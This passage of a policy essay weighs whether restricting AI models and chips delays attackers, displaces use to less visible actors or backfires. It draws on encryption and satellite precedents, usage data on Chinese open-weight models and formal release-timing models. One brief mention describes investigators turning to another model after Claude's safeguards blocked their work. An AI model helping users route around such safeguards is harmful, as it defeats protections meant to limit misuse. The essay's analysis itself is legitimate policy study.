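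The United States had a similar experience with hardware. In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed. Congress worried that the manufacturers had given China useful technical advice while helping to investigate the failures. It moved commercial satellites back onto the munitions list from March 1999, so companies needed State Department licences to export satellites and many of their parts, even to allies.

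A Franco-Italian manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded by selling satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts. China launched several of them, beginning in 2005. In 2013 the company acknowledged that some had contained American parts and blamed its suppliers. Replacing every component was evidently harder than the company had suggested, but the rules had still failed to keep the satellites off Chinese rockets.

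The US share of commercial satellite sales fell from well over half in the late 1990s to well under half in the mid-2000s. American manufacturers blamed the rules, which made their satellites slower to buy and impossible to launch cheaply from China. Others pointed to the collapse in telecommunications investment after 2000, which left so few orders that losing a handful could change a country's share. European manufacturers had also been merging and improving, and their own governments often bought from them. Satellites take two or three years to build, so the first sales after March 1999 came mostly from earlier orders, which also complicates the manufacturers' case. American suppliers certainly lost business because of the rules, but we can't tell how much from the fall in market share. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's looser controls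 but still forbade exports to China.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Model weights, like PGP, can be copied for almost no money, so restricting either after publication achieves little. Both encryption and AI also have competent developers outside the United States. When the US government held a competition for a new encryption standard in 1997, foreign entrants submitted 10 of the 15 entries, and two Belgians won. Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models.

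Lawful demand is also large. By 2000, more than half the House, 258 members, had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the rules on encryption, which banks and software companies needed for online commerce. Start-ups that build products on Chinese models objected in much the same way in July 2026, when the US government was considering restrictions.

A major difference between encryption and frontier AI is the hardware needed to develop them. Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a student, and a good programmer could write strong encryption from a published description. Training a frontier AI model takes a large supply of advanced chips. A government that controls those chips can slow foreign developers, as it never could with cryptographers, but it loses that advantage once somebody publishes the model's weights.

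The satellite rules are a closer precedent for chip controls, since both restrict hardware that takes years to replace. But in 1999 a customer who couldn't get an American satellite could order a European one of similar quality, whereas Huawei's AI chips are still far behind Nvidia's.

An even more important difference is that encryption mainly protects whoever uses it, while a capable AI model can help with attack as well as defence. Criminals can use encryption to hide their activities, but not to break into a power station or design a virus, so wider access to it made most people safer. Nobody can assume that the spread of AI will have the same result.

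The controls on encryption could also partly achieve their goal. The NSA benefited from every foreigner who kept using a browser with weak encryption, even if thousands of others installed PGP. A government trying to prevent an engineered pandemic gains much less from keeping a model away from most people if the few who would misuse it can still download a copy.

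## Does restricting AI move it to less visible actors?

US export controls on encryption led some American companies to hire programmers abroad. Opponents of restricting AI predict a worse outcome, in which development and use move to people nobody supervises and everyone is less safe than if governments had done nothing.

That prediction combines two claims: that a restriction causes *displacement*, the movement of development or use to actors or places outside its reach, and that the displaced activity does more harm than the restriction prevents. A restriction backfires only if both are true, and most of the evidence concerns only displacement.

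### Five kinds of displacement

| What happens | How a restriction could cause it | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Developers relocate | Rules make training harder in one country, so companies work in a laxer one | New laboratories, staff or rented chips abroad soon after the rules |
| Companies keep models in-house | Rules apply when a company sells or publishes a model, so it uses its best one only for its own work | A growing gap between what a company uses and what it offers customers |
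| States work in secret | An agreement bans some research, so a government that wants the military benefit hides its project | Unexplained purchases of chips and electricity, and experts who stop publishing |
| Users switch | Closed models refuse more requests or require identity checks, so users turn to models nobody monitors | Unmonitored use growing faster among people the rules affect than among others |
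| Cautious developers drop out | Only conscientious companies obey, so careless ones take their place | Fewer leading models from developers who test for dangers |

Most of these signs could have other causes. A company may open a laboratory abroad because electricity is cheap there, or hold back a model because it isn't ready.

### What *The Open-Weight Paradox* measured

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open-weight models may reduce what governments can see without reducing the danger much. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned with countries that can't train their own models. He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the processors that AI needs. If richer countries restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to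 use unapproved AI tools, rely more on foreign cloud companies and move to providers outside Western regulation.

In his conclusion, he names two signs that this is happening: the spread of compressed models and users switching to AI services in other countries. Compression, or *quantization*, stores each parameter of a model with fewer bits. Qwen3.5-9B, one of his examples, has nine billion parameters, which take up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At 4 bits they take up about 4.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

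Neither of Gomes's two signs of displacement, compressed models and foreign services, measures it. He reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that free programs let people run compressed ones at home. But the two million include models of every kind, and the total doesn't show who uses them or what those people would otherwise have used. He gives no figure for how many users switched to foreign services. Falling costs are also a good reason to expect growth without any restriction. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

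A survey by the consultancy Gartner comes closer. Of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% had evidence or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organization had prohibited. But Gomes offers no comparison with organizations that had no ban, where employees may have used the same tools just as much. Many public tools also run closed models, so developers could still see activity that employers could not.

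Showing that a restriction caused displacement requires a comparison group. If *R* is the share of AI use that nobody monitors in a country with the restriction, and *C* is the share in a similar country without it, the restriction's effect between an earlier and a later date is:

*D = (R_later − R_earlier) − (C_later − C_earlier)*

Suppose unmonitored use rises from 20% to 50% in the first country and from 20% to 45% in the second. Someone looking only at the first country would attribute the whole 30-point rise to the restriction, when it caused only five points of it. These figures are invented, but all of Gomes's evidence covers one country at a time, so it can't separate displacement from growth that would have happened anyway.

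Gomes claims less than his title suggests. He accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and argues only that displacement may cancel the gain if governments offer no alternative. As an alternative, he proposes building controls into new AI chips. Large training runs would leave a signed record, the most capable models would run only as registered copies, and the hardware would have to prove periodically that it complied. He acknowledges that older chips would work without these controls for years. The rules on training records and registered copies would also apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, so they would do little about the compressed models on laptops that he counts as a sign of displacement.

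### Why American companies use Chinese models

In August 2026, American customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, sent 60% of their tokens to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026) takes the figure from a report that the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published on 20 November. The figure is a poor measure of the whole market. OpenRouter's records don't include companies that run models on their own servers, and the committees say such records could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. But a company that buys only from OpenAI or Anthropic has little need for OpenRouter, so the service probably attracts customers looking for cheaper models.

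In a seven-month investigation, the committees studied three companies closely. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one assistant built on them handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash sends some tasks to Moonshot's Kimi, as its co-founder has said publicly. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5. The committees call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases can't show how common such use is.

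All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers buy access from a developer or host. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* cites a study that found closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. The committees did not work out what a company pays to run a model itself, so the real saving may be smaller for Airbnb. Airbnb also said closed models gave it "limited flexibility", and the telephone company AT&T wanted more control over its data. AT&T already uses open models for about a quarter of its AI work and expects that to reach 80%.

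Government restrictions explain little of American companies' use of Chinese AI. Officials had "stopped short of restricting" Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Restrictions on American models came too late to explain the best-known cases. Airbnb launched its Qwen assistant in 2025, and Anysphere released Composer 2 in March 2026, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026).

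On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department shut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide because of concerns about cyberattacks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, at about a fifth of the price of the leading American models, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Z.ai's founder used the moment to lament the sudden restriction of some frontier models. These events alone can't show whether the shutdown moved customers to Z.ai, because a cheaper and better open-weight model would have attracted customers anyway. Separating the two effects would require comparing Anthropic's former customers with companies that had never used its models.

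Use of Chinese models was also growing fast well before June. Their share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, according to Fedasiuk's *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 they had led American models on OpenRouter for 20 weeks in a row, so that run began in late April, more than six weeks before the shutdown. Among American companies on OpenRouter, the Chinese share of token usage rose from under 10% in July 2025 to about 60% a year later, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The shutdown may have added to the last part of that rise, but it can't have caused most of it.

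The committees mention both causes. In July the House Homeland Security Committee said it was examining whether American companies had to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones. Its letter to DoorDash also listed customization and a wish not to depend on a few closed developers among the causes. If price and flexibility matter most, relaxing restrictions on closed models won't bring many customers back. A cheaper American open-weight model might, and the committees recommend a national programme to develop one, with public computing power and guaranteed government purchases.

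The Hugging Face case is better evidence that a restriction led people to switch models. The company's investigators turned to GLM-5.2 after Claude's safeguards blocked their work, and the switch helped the defenders.

When a company switches to an open-weight model, some observers lose more visibility than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody can centrally monitor these models. A company can also adapt and rename one and sell it inside another product. Anysphere, for example, disclosed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after releasing the product. But Airbnb can still see what Qwen does on Airbnb's servers, and the congressional committees learned about the company's use of Qwen by asking. Criminals would not answer such an inquiry, so these companies are poor evidence about the users who most worry supporters of restriction.

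### Training that moves or goes into hiding

Relocation has the best evidence of the five mechanisms. Chinese developers rented restricted chips in South-East Asia because they couldn't import them, and Moonshot has since looked for capacity in Europe. Smuggling is an even clearer effect of the controls, because the chips wouldn't need to be smuggled if they were legal to import. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months before US prosecutors broke it up in 2025.

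$160 million buys about 5,000 H100 chips at roughly $31,000 each. That is less than 1% of the number of chips US officials later approved for Chinese buyers, so this network replaced little of what the controls withheld. But 5,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in a little over three weeks. Displacement on this scale can therefore defeat a policy aimed at a fixed capability, even if it is too small to undermine one aimed at the frontier.

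Activity that moves abroad can remain visible. Gomes quotes a 2024 paper in which Girish Sastry and others call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 would need about 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from anyone watching the electricity supply. The 5,000 smuggled chips would be easier to hide because they would need only 3.5 megawatts.

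A published model can also reveal which chips its developer used. The research group UnemploymentLabs examined the random numbers that set a model's initial weights before training. Those numbers depend partly on how many processing units the chip has, so the group could test which hardware would reproduce traces of them in the published weights. Six recent Chinese models, including Kimi K3, matched Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). The group confirmed the match for K3 and one DeepSeek model on real Blackwell chips. The method can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. It also works only on open-weight models, so it would miss secret military projects and models that companies keep private.

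The argument that restrictions would lead states to develop AI in secret rests on incentives. A government that signed an agreement but secretly continued development could gain a large military and economic advantage over rivals that stopped. That is a good reason to insist on inspections, but it is an inference about what governments would do, not evidence that a restriction has led any government to develop AI in secret.

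Rules on releasing models could also lead companies to keep them internal. The American AI Security Act, for example, would require a review before release, so a company could postpone the review by using the model only for its own research. Outsiders would then have less chance to test it. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows that a company can hold back a leading model and still benefit from it, but Anthropic did so by choice and gave many other organizations access. To support the argument that rules have this effect, researchers would need to find companies delaying releases after a rule took effect while using the unreleased models more.

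### Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made many of these predictions in *AI pause will likely backfire*, a response to calls for governments to stop the development of more powerful models. She expected a pause to weaken AI safety research, because researchers could experiment only on GPT-4 or weaker models. She also expected some development to move underground or abroad during the pause, and capabilities to jump suddenly when it ended.

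Belrose distinguishes an ideal pause, which every capable country would join, from the pause governments would realistically adopt. Under a realistic pause, she expects illegal laboratories to train models remotely on hardware in other countries. The researchers least concerned about safety would join foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would invest more in AI to overtake those inside it. Enforcement would get harder each year as chips became cheaper and smaller.

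The predicted jump comes from what she calls a *hardware overhang*. Most proposals would stop work on models but not on chips. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Developers could use all the added computing power as soon as the pause ended, so one large change would replace many small ones that people could have learned from.

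This objection is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. At Belrose's rate, six months of progress in chips would add only about 15%. The jump when the pause ends would be larger if developers stockpiled chips and smaller if governments lifted the pause gradually, though she doubts governments would manage that well.

One reader on the forum LessWrong objected to Belrose placing the burden of proof on supporters of a pause. The reader argued that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, and that the burden shifts once there is good reason to think AI might cause one. The reader also thought the real disagreement was over whether other countries would join. Others defended a national pause as a stop-gap on the way to international regulation. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't mean a global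 agreement will follow, and that its supporters have to consider what happens if none does. She also opposes a global pause, because she fears the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

Belrose herself assumes that development outside the pause would continue at a "somewhat reduced pace". This weakens the claim that a pause is useless if development moves elsewhere, because slower development there gives everyone more time, even if the work is less careful.

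Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the 2023 debate, describes how a pause could leave careless developers in charge. Companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a pause that governments can't enforce on the rest holds back only the careful ones. The argument applies best to voluntary commitments. A law that a government enforces against every developer in its territory doesn't favour the careless ones there, though it can still favour developers abroad.

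Some later events fit this argument. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but that did not stop Z.ai from publishing a model about four months later that approached it in some cyber skills. However, Anthropic stayed at the frontier and kept selling other models, so this isn't a case of a cautious developer dropping out. It is also unclear whether Z.ai would have waited if Anthropic had released its model in April. Belrose's full set of predictions remains untested because neither the United States nor China has adopted the kind of pause she describes.

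### How harmful the displaced activity has to be

Suppose an activity would do a certain amount of harm without a restriction. The restriction stops part of it and displaces a share *d*. Each unit of displaced activity then does *k* times as much harm as it did before. The total harm rises only if:

*d × k > 1*

| Share displaced | Increase in harm per unit needed for the restriction to backfire |
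|---|---|
| 10% | More than 10 times |
| 25% | More than 4 times |
| 50% | More than 2 times |
| 80% | More than 1.25 times |

Displaced work may be more dangerous because nobody tests it, or less dangerous because it is slower and uses fewer chips. If half of a country's AI development moves abroad and proceeds there at half its former speed, each step of progress would have to be more than four times as dangerous as it was at home to outweigh the restriction's benefit. The displaced share, *d*, can exceed 1 if a restriction attracts new developers, as Belrose expects when governments see a chance to overtake their rivals. Even a restriction that doesn't backfire can be bad policy if it blocks useful research or slows defenders.

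The share displaced should measure potential harm rather than the number of users. Suppose a closed developer with a million customers starts checking identities, and 1% of them leave for an open-weight model. If that 1% includes every criminal, the check has displaced almost all of the potential harm. The developer can also no longer refuse the criminals' requests or report these users to the police.

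As an example of the harm that can follow, the committees' report describes break-ins at several South Korean financial institutions, including some of the country's largest banks, in late September and early October 2026. Public reports said the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker may have used DeepSeek simply because it was cheap and convenient, so the case doesn't show that a restriction led to that choice.

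When an identity check drives a criminal to an open-weight model, whether the check backfires depends on how much worse that model is at hacking. If it is much worse, the check may still reduce harm, because the criminal's loss of ability outweighs the developer's loss of supervision. If it is only a few months behind, the criminal loses little ability and the developer can no longer monitor them.

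## When restriction works, when it is futile and when it backfires

Keeping a model from the public delays lawful users as well as attackers, and the two delays can differ greatly. A criminal gang might switch to an open-weight model within days, while a small hospital needs months to find the money and someone who can run one. Commey (2026) models this difference mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

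### Three groups and four release policies

The model begins after a laboratory has trained an AI useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds it, *sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil a closed model, buy access through a middleman or download a foreign model. *Opportunistic adversaries* have few resources and become more numerous as access gets easier. *Distributed defenders* are the many separate maintainers and organizations that protect software.

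Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, people can use the model only through its developer. With a defender-first window, selected defenders get it early and the public gets the weights later. Under the other two policies, the public gets the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with almost no restrictions. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards but that the safeguards still deter many opportunists.

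Under controlled access, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. The average wait is 1/λ years, where λ is the group's yearly rate of finding one. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Like all his baseline figures, these are assumptions, not estimates.

The time a group spends with the capability, with later access counting for less, is:

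*A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))*

Here *ρ* is the discount rate. Since *A* rises with λ, controlled access gives adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey calls this *access inversion*. This alone does not justify publishing the model, because publication would also help adversaries still looking for a substitute.

He therefore calculates how much capability immediate release would add for each group by a chosen date, *t* years later:

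*ΔC = q × e^(−λt)*

The model's usefulness to the group is *q*, and the rest is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. The table applies the baseline rates after one year, assuming the model is equally useful to everyone.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Share of the model's usefulness that release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39% |
| Distributed defenders | 50% | 50% |
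| Opportunistic adversaries | Close to 0% | Close to 100% |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunists most of all. In a simplified version of the model, publishing can become better for society than control once sophisticated adversaries find substitutes quickly enough. The speed needed is lower when wide participation makes defenders more productive. But control is better at any speed if opportunists would do enough damage or if publication risks a large irreversible loss.

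A defender-first window provides a head start only if the selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability is:

*P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

In this formula, λ is the adversaries' rate. At the baseline, defenders take about five months on average, and a four-month window succeeds about half the time. If defenders take two years and adversaries need only three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time. A longer window would barely help, because adversaries usually find a substitute long before defenders are ready.

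### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

In the baseline case, the defender-first window did best, slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. When he widened the ranges of the inputs, controlled access came first in 32.3% and open weights with safeguards in 33.4%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and don't measure how likely each policy is to be right.

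Comparing the 2,048 combinations with one another is more informative. Controlled access won only 2.5% of the combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but 38.2% of those where it was in the highest quarter. Much of the dispute over open weights therefore depends on how much harm unskilled attackers would do with them.

The model assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. That is reasonable for theft or purchased accounts but not for the publication of an open-weight model, which gives everyone a substitute on the same day. The outcome then depends on how soon each group can use it, which Commey tests separately by adding delays after publication. He finds that publishing at once with safeguards beats the defender-first window only if defenders can put the model to work sooner than sophisticated adversaries can.

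He also treats a substitute as either adequate or not, but a model can be an adequate substitute for attacking browsers and a poor one for breaking into a defended network. GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at writing attacks on Chrome but didn't clearly match it at everything else. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3, working with Anthropic's researchers, also found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

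Nobody has measured the model's most important inputs. Commey lists six, including how long adversaries need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from attackers who act only because access is easy. The lag between closed and open-weight models doesn't measure any of these, because a gang with stolen accounts doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model, and a hospital may still lack working protection long after one appears.

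*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) supports early access for defenders more firmly. It models a race in which the attacker only has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The model assumes that a patch takes about 63 days to reach everyone, based on the average repair time in the software industry. If both sides always have the same AI, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per weekly round. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first brings it back to 0.27, and the best early-access window lasts about 168 days.

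The 168-day window depends on attackers staying a full generation behind until it closes. If it had started when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it would have lasted until late September, more than five weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Landolt and colleagues also estimated each model's abilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play a panel of five security experts. Their explanation of why defenders need a head start is more reliable than the number of days.

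### A simplified test of withholding

A much simpler test, which is only an illustration and not part of either paper, compares what withholding saves with what it costs. Withholding a model pays if:

*h × Da > b × Du + x*

In this test, restriction averts harm *h* for each of the *Da* months it delays attackers. Defenders and other lawful users lose benefit *b* for each of the *Du* months it delays them. The loss from displacement is *x*.

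Suppose *h* is 10, *b* is 2 and *x* is 0. If withholding delays everyone by four months, it prevents 40 units of harm and forgoes 8 units of benefit, so it is worthwhile. If attackers find a substitute in half a month while lawful users wait six months, it prevents only 5 units of harm and forgoes 12 of benefit. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, and only the delays differ. Because a month of attack does five times as much harm as a month of lawful use does good, withholding is worthwhile with these values only if it delays attackers at least a fifth as long as lawful users.

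The average delay for attackers can be misleading, as Commey's separate attacker groups show. Suppose sophisticated attackers cause 8 of the 10 units of monthly harm and find a substitute in half a month, while opportunists cause the other 2 and take six months. Withholding then prevents 4 units of harm from the first group and 12 from the second. The total of 16 exceeds the same loss of 12, so withholding is worthwhile after all, mainly because it delays the less capable attackers.

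Commey's model differs from this test in other ways. Delays are random, later gains count for less, and harm rises disproportionately as attackers' lead over defenders grows. The model adds a penalty for publication because nobody can recall the weights. It also compares four policies, while the test considers only whether to withhold. Unlike the test, it has no separate term for displacement.

The test gives every month of delay the same value, although a delay can be worth much more if defenders use it. Suppose attackers would do 10 units of harm a month, and a four-month delay lets defenders finish a patch that halves the harm afterwards. The delay then averts 40 units while it lasts and another 5 in every later month. If nobody works on the patch, the delay only makes attackers start four months later. The buffer inequality shows whether defenders can finish in time, and the test shows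 whether the delay's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

A developer's incentives may differ from society's interests. A company that sells access to a model still earns revenue from withholding it when attackers already have a substitute, so Commey expects the company to restrict too much when it doesn't suffer the harm from weaker defence. A company that profits when others build on its model may publish too readily, because third parties suffer most of the harm from misuse.

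### Why one society can accept a model that another can't

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add something both models largely leave out: how well a society can cope with an attack. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. It judges the risk of publishing a model on four dimensions:

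- The *deployment environment* is where and how people use the model, including the local rules and the oversight available.
- The *threat source* is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from criminals to careless operators.
- The *enabling capability* is what the model can do towards a particular harm once someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further.
- *Societal resilience* is a society's capacity to withstand the harm and recover from it.

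The deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability determine how much risk a release creates. Societal resilience determines how much risk society can absorb, and a release becomes unacceptable when its risk exceeds that amount. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge all four factors together but give no formula for doing so.

Open weights raise the risk because a developer can't limit where people run the model, and because unskilled users can download copies whose safeguards someone else has removed. The framework therefore sets a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for closed ones.

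Suppose a model can turn published security fixes into working attacks. In one country, most computers update automatically and hospitals can switch to backup systems. In another, many hospitals run old software that nobody supports. An attack that causes a few hours' disruption in the first country could close hospitals for weeks in the second. The first country might reasonably accept the model's release while the second rejects it. The second could still accept it two years later, after replacing its old systems.

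People in both countries can download the weights, so a developer who publishes because its own country is well prepared also exposes countries that aren't. The framework has no rule for whose resilience the decision should depend on. Using the least prepared country as the standard could block almost every capable model, while using the developer's own would leave people elsewhere to bear the risk. With a pathogen, even the well-prepared country would be exposed, because an outbreak can spread across borders.

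Resilience can also mean either the defences a society already has or its ability to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues use the second meaning, defining resilience as the ability to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. By that definition, a government with few defences could be resilient if it could build them quickly. That ability helps if the danger is a year away, but if a model is published tomorrow, only existing defences will be in place.

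Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish green models with ordinary precautions, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should hold back red ones. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Security partners tested the model before Z.ai offered broader access and then published the weights. Z.ai helped write the framework, so it is partly assessing its own conduct. They don't say which zone GLM-5.3 was in or how resilient Z.ai thought the world was, so outsiders can't check the decision.

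### The cases side by side

The table compares the main restrictions, real and proposed. "Producers" means those who can make or supply the restricted item or a close substitute.

| Case | Scarce input | Independent producers | Delay gained | Time defence needs | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Nine states | Decades | No adequate defence | None known to terrorists |
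| Encryption exports, 1990s | None | 512 foreign makers and distributors by 1999 | None for determined users, years for many others | Encryption is itself a defence | Some work and sales moved abroad |
| US chip controls | Advanced chips | One dominant designer and one dominant manufacturer | Unconfirmed reports of several months | Depends on the threat | Chinese companies rented chips abroad or used smuggled ones |
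| Blocking Kimi K3 in the United States (considered) | None after publication | Several Chinese developers | None for criminals | Months for many organizations | Untested |
| Withholding Claude Mythos Preview | Frontier-scale training | At least two in April, more by August | About four months for one skill | Days for browsers, months or years for much other software | Unproven |
| Banning publication of expert-virologist models (proposed) | Training computation, for a few years | A handful at first | Untested | Years | Untested |
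| Screening DNA orders | Made-to-order DNA | Many companies | Unmeasured | Years for vaccines and clean air | Customers can go to companies that don't check |

Restricting a physical material that every weapon needs produced the longest delay, while restricting something people can copy produces the shortest. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and some haven't happened, but the pattern is consistent with the test. Scarcity and a small number of producers make *Da* longer, and how much of the delay is useful depends on how much time defence needs.

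### Conditions for success

A restriction works when attackers can't easily replace what it withholds. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one for training frontier models, but not for running a model that is already on someone's computer.

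The restriction must also bind nearly every developer. Suppose each developer able to make a certain model has a 20% chance of publishing it within a year, independently of the others. With two developers, the chance that nobody publishes is 64%. With five, it falls to 33%, and with ten, to 11%. The 20% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a restriction can work at first and fail later, as the number of developers grows through the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe.

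Governments could temporarily reduce that number. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some of China's most advanced open models. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told his staff that real security comes from wide participation and oversight, not technological barriers. If Beijing did impose such limits, American restrictions on open weights would be much more likely to delay attackers.

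Restrictions do less harm when they leave most lawful users alone. DNA screening does this well, since a laboratory can still get its order after a check. Controlled access does it less well if the developer takes weeks to approve a security team. Commey suggests that hospitals and other critical services keep a vetted model on their own computers for emergencies. The developer would not have to publish the model. This would reduce *Du* without reducing *Da*, unless someone stole the model.

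Finally, a temporary restriction has to last until the defence is ready. Withholding Mythos Preview gave Mozilla enough time, but many volunteer maintainers needed longer. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and sends the most urgent ones to the organizations that need to act. Commey notes that Gold Eagle had begun taking reports but had published no results on repair times. If Gold Eagle speeds up repairs, a four-month delay will protect more people than it did in 2026.

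### When attackers already have a substitute

A restriction is futile against an attacker who can already get something equally good. *Da* is then zero, so the restriction prevents no harm from that attacker, however dangerous the model is. Commey considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute. Controlling the model doesn't change what that state can do, but it may deny domestic defenders a useful tool. Only preventing misuse by other people can then justify the restriction.

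For the same reason, blocking Kimi K3 after its publication would have been futile against criminals. As of October 2026, the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Listing them might have hurt their business and delayed later models, but could not have removed K3 from anyone's computer.

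A restriction that fails against skilled attackers can still work against other people. Encryption controls, for example, still affected people who kept their browsers' default settings. Default safeguards on an open-weight model may stop a bored teenager but not a professional gang. That could prevent a great deal of petty fraud, but it would help little if the main fear were a single engineered pandemic.

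### When restriction increases the harm

A restriction can cost too much without increasing total harm. To separate the two outcomes, let *g* be the part of the monthly loss *b* that comes from weaker defence. The rest is lost convenience, research or income. If *x* counts only the extra harm from displaced activity, the restriction backfires when:

*g × Du + x > h × Da*

In the earlier example, withholding delayed attackers by half a month and lawful users by six months, and averted 5 units of harm. If weaker defence accounted for 1.5 of the 2 units lost each month, it would cause 9 units of additional harm, and the restriction would backfire. If weaker defence accounted for only 0.5, it would cause 3 units of additional harm. The restriction would then reduce harm by 2 units overall, too little to justify losing 9 units of other benefits.

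The risk is therefore greatest when defenders rely on the restricted model, attackers have another one, and the restriction pushes users toward more dangerous activity. Governments can reduce the last problem by offering a supervised alternative. Gomes suggests monitored cloud services with subsidized access. He expects these to keep more users where someone can audit them. People determined to avoid oversight would still leave.

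None of the AI cases shows that a restriction increased total harm. The closest is the Hugging Face investigation, in which closed models' safeguards delayed defenders. But that delay has to be weighed against the attacks the safeguards prevented, which nobody has counted. Smuggling is also weak evidence that restrictions backfire. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China. If confirmed, this would show that the restriction displaced the chip trade, but not that it increased harm.

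### Cases that fit badly

Encryption controls had all three outcomes. They probably helped the NSA read ordinary foreigners' messages, they did little against determined users, and they left behind a weak encryption mode that still made websites vulnerable in 2015. Whether they worked overall depends on how one values surveillance against private security. The test can't resolve this, because people may disagree about whether letting the NSA read a message prevents harm or causes it.

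Chip controls fit poorly because their main purpose is to keep China's government and armed forces behind the United States, not to delay a particular kind of attack. A nine-month lead could be valuable in a military contest even if it didn't delay criminals at all. The lead might also matter only if it lasted until a crisis, so multiplying a monthly benefit by the number of months is a poor measure of its value.

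For biological weapons, *h* is an estimate of harm from an event that may never happen. Suppose a model raises the chance of a catastrophic pandemic by 0.1% a month, and such a pandemic would do 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units a month, the same as in the earlier example. If the true increase is 0.001%, the expected harm is only 0.1 units a month. The trial with 153 novices can't distinguish between these possibilities. Someone especially averse to catastrophe might also refuse to judge by expected harm, and restrict the model even if the test favored leaving it unrestricted.

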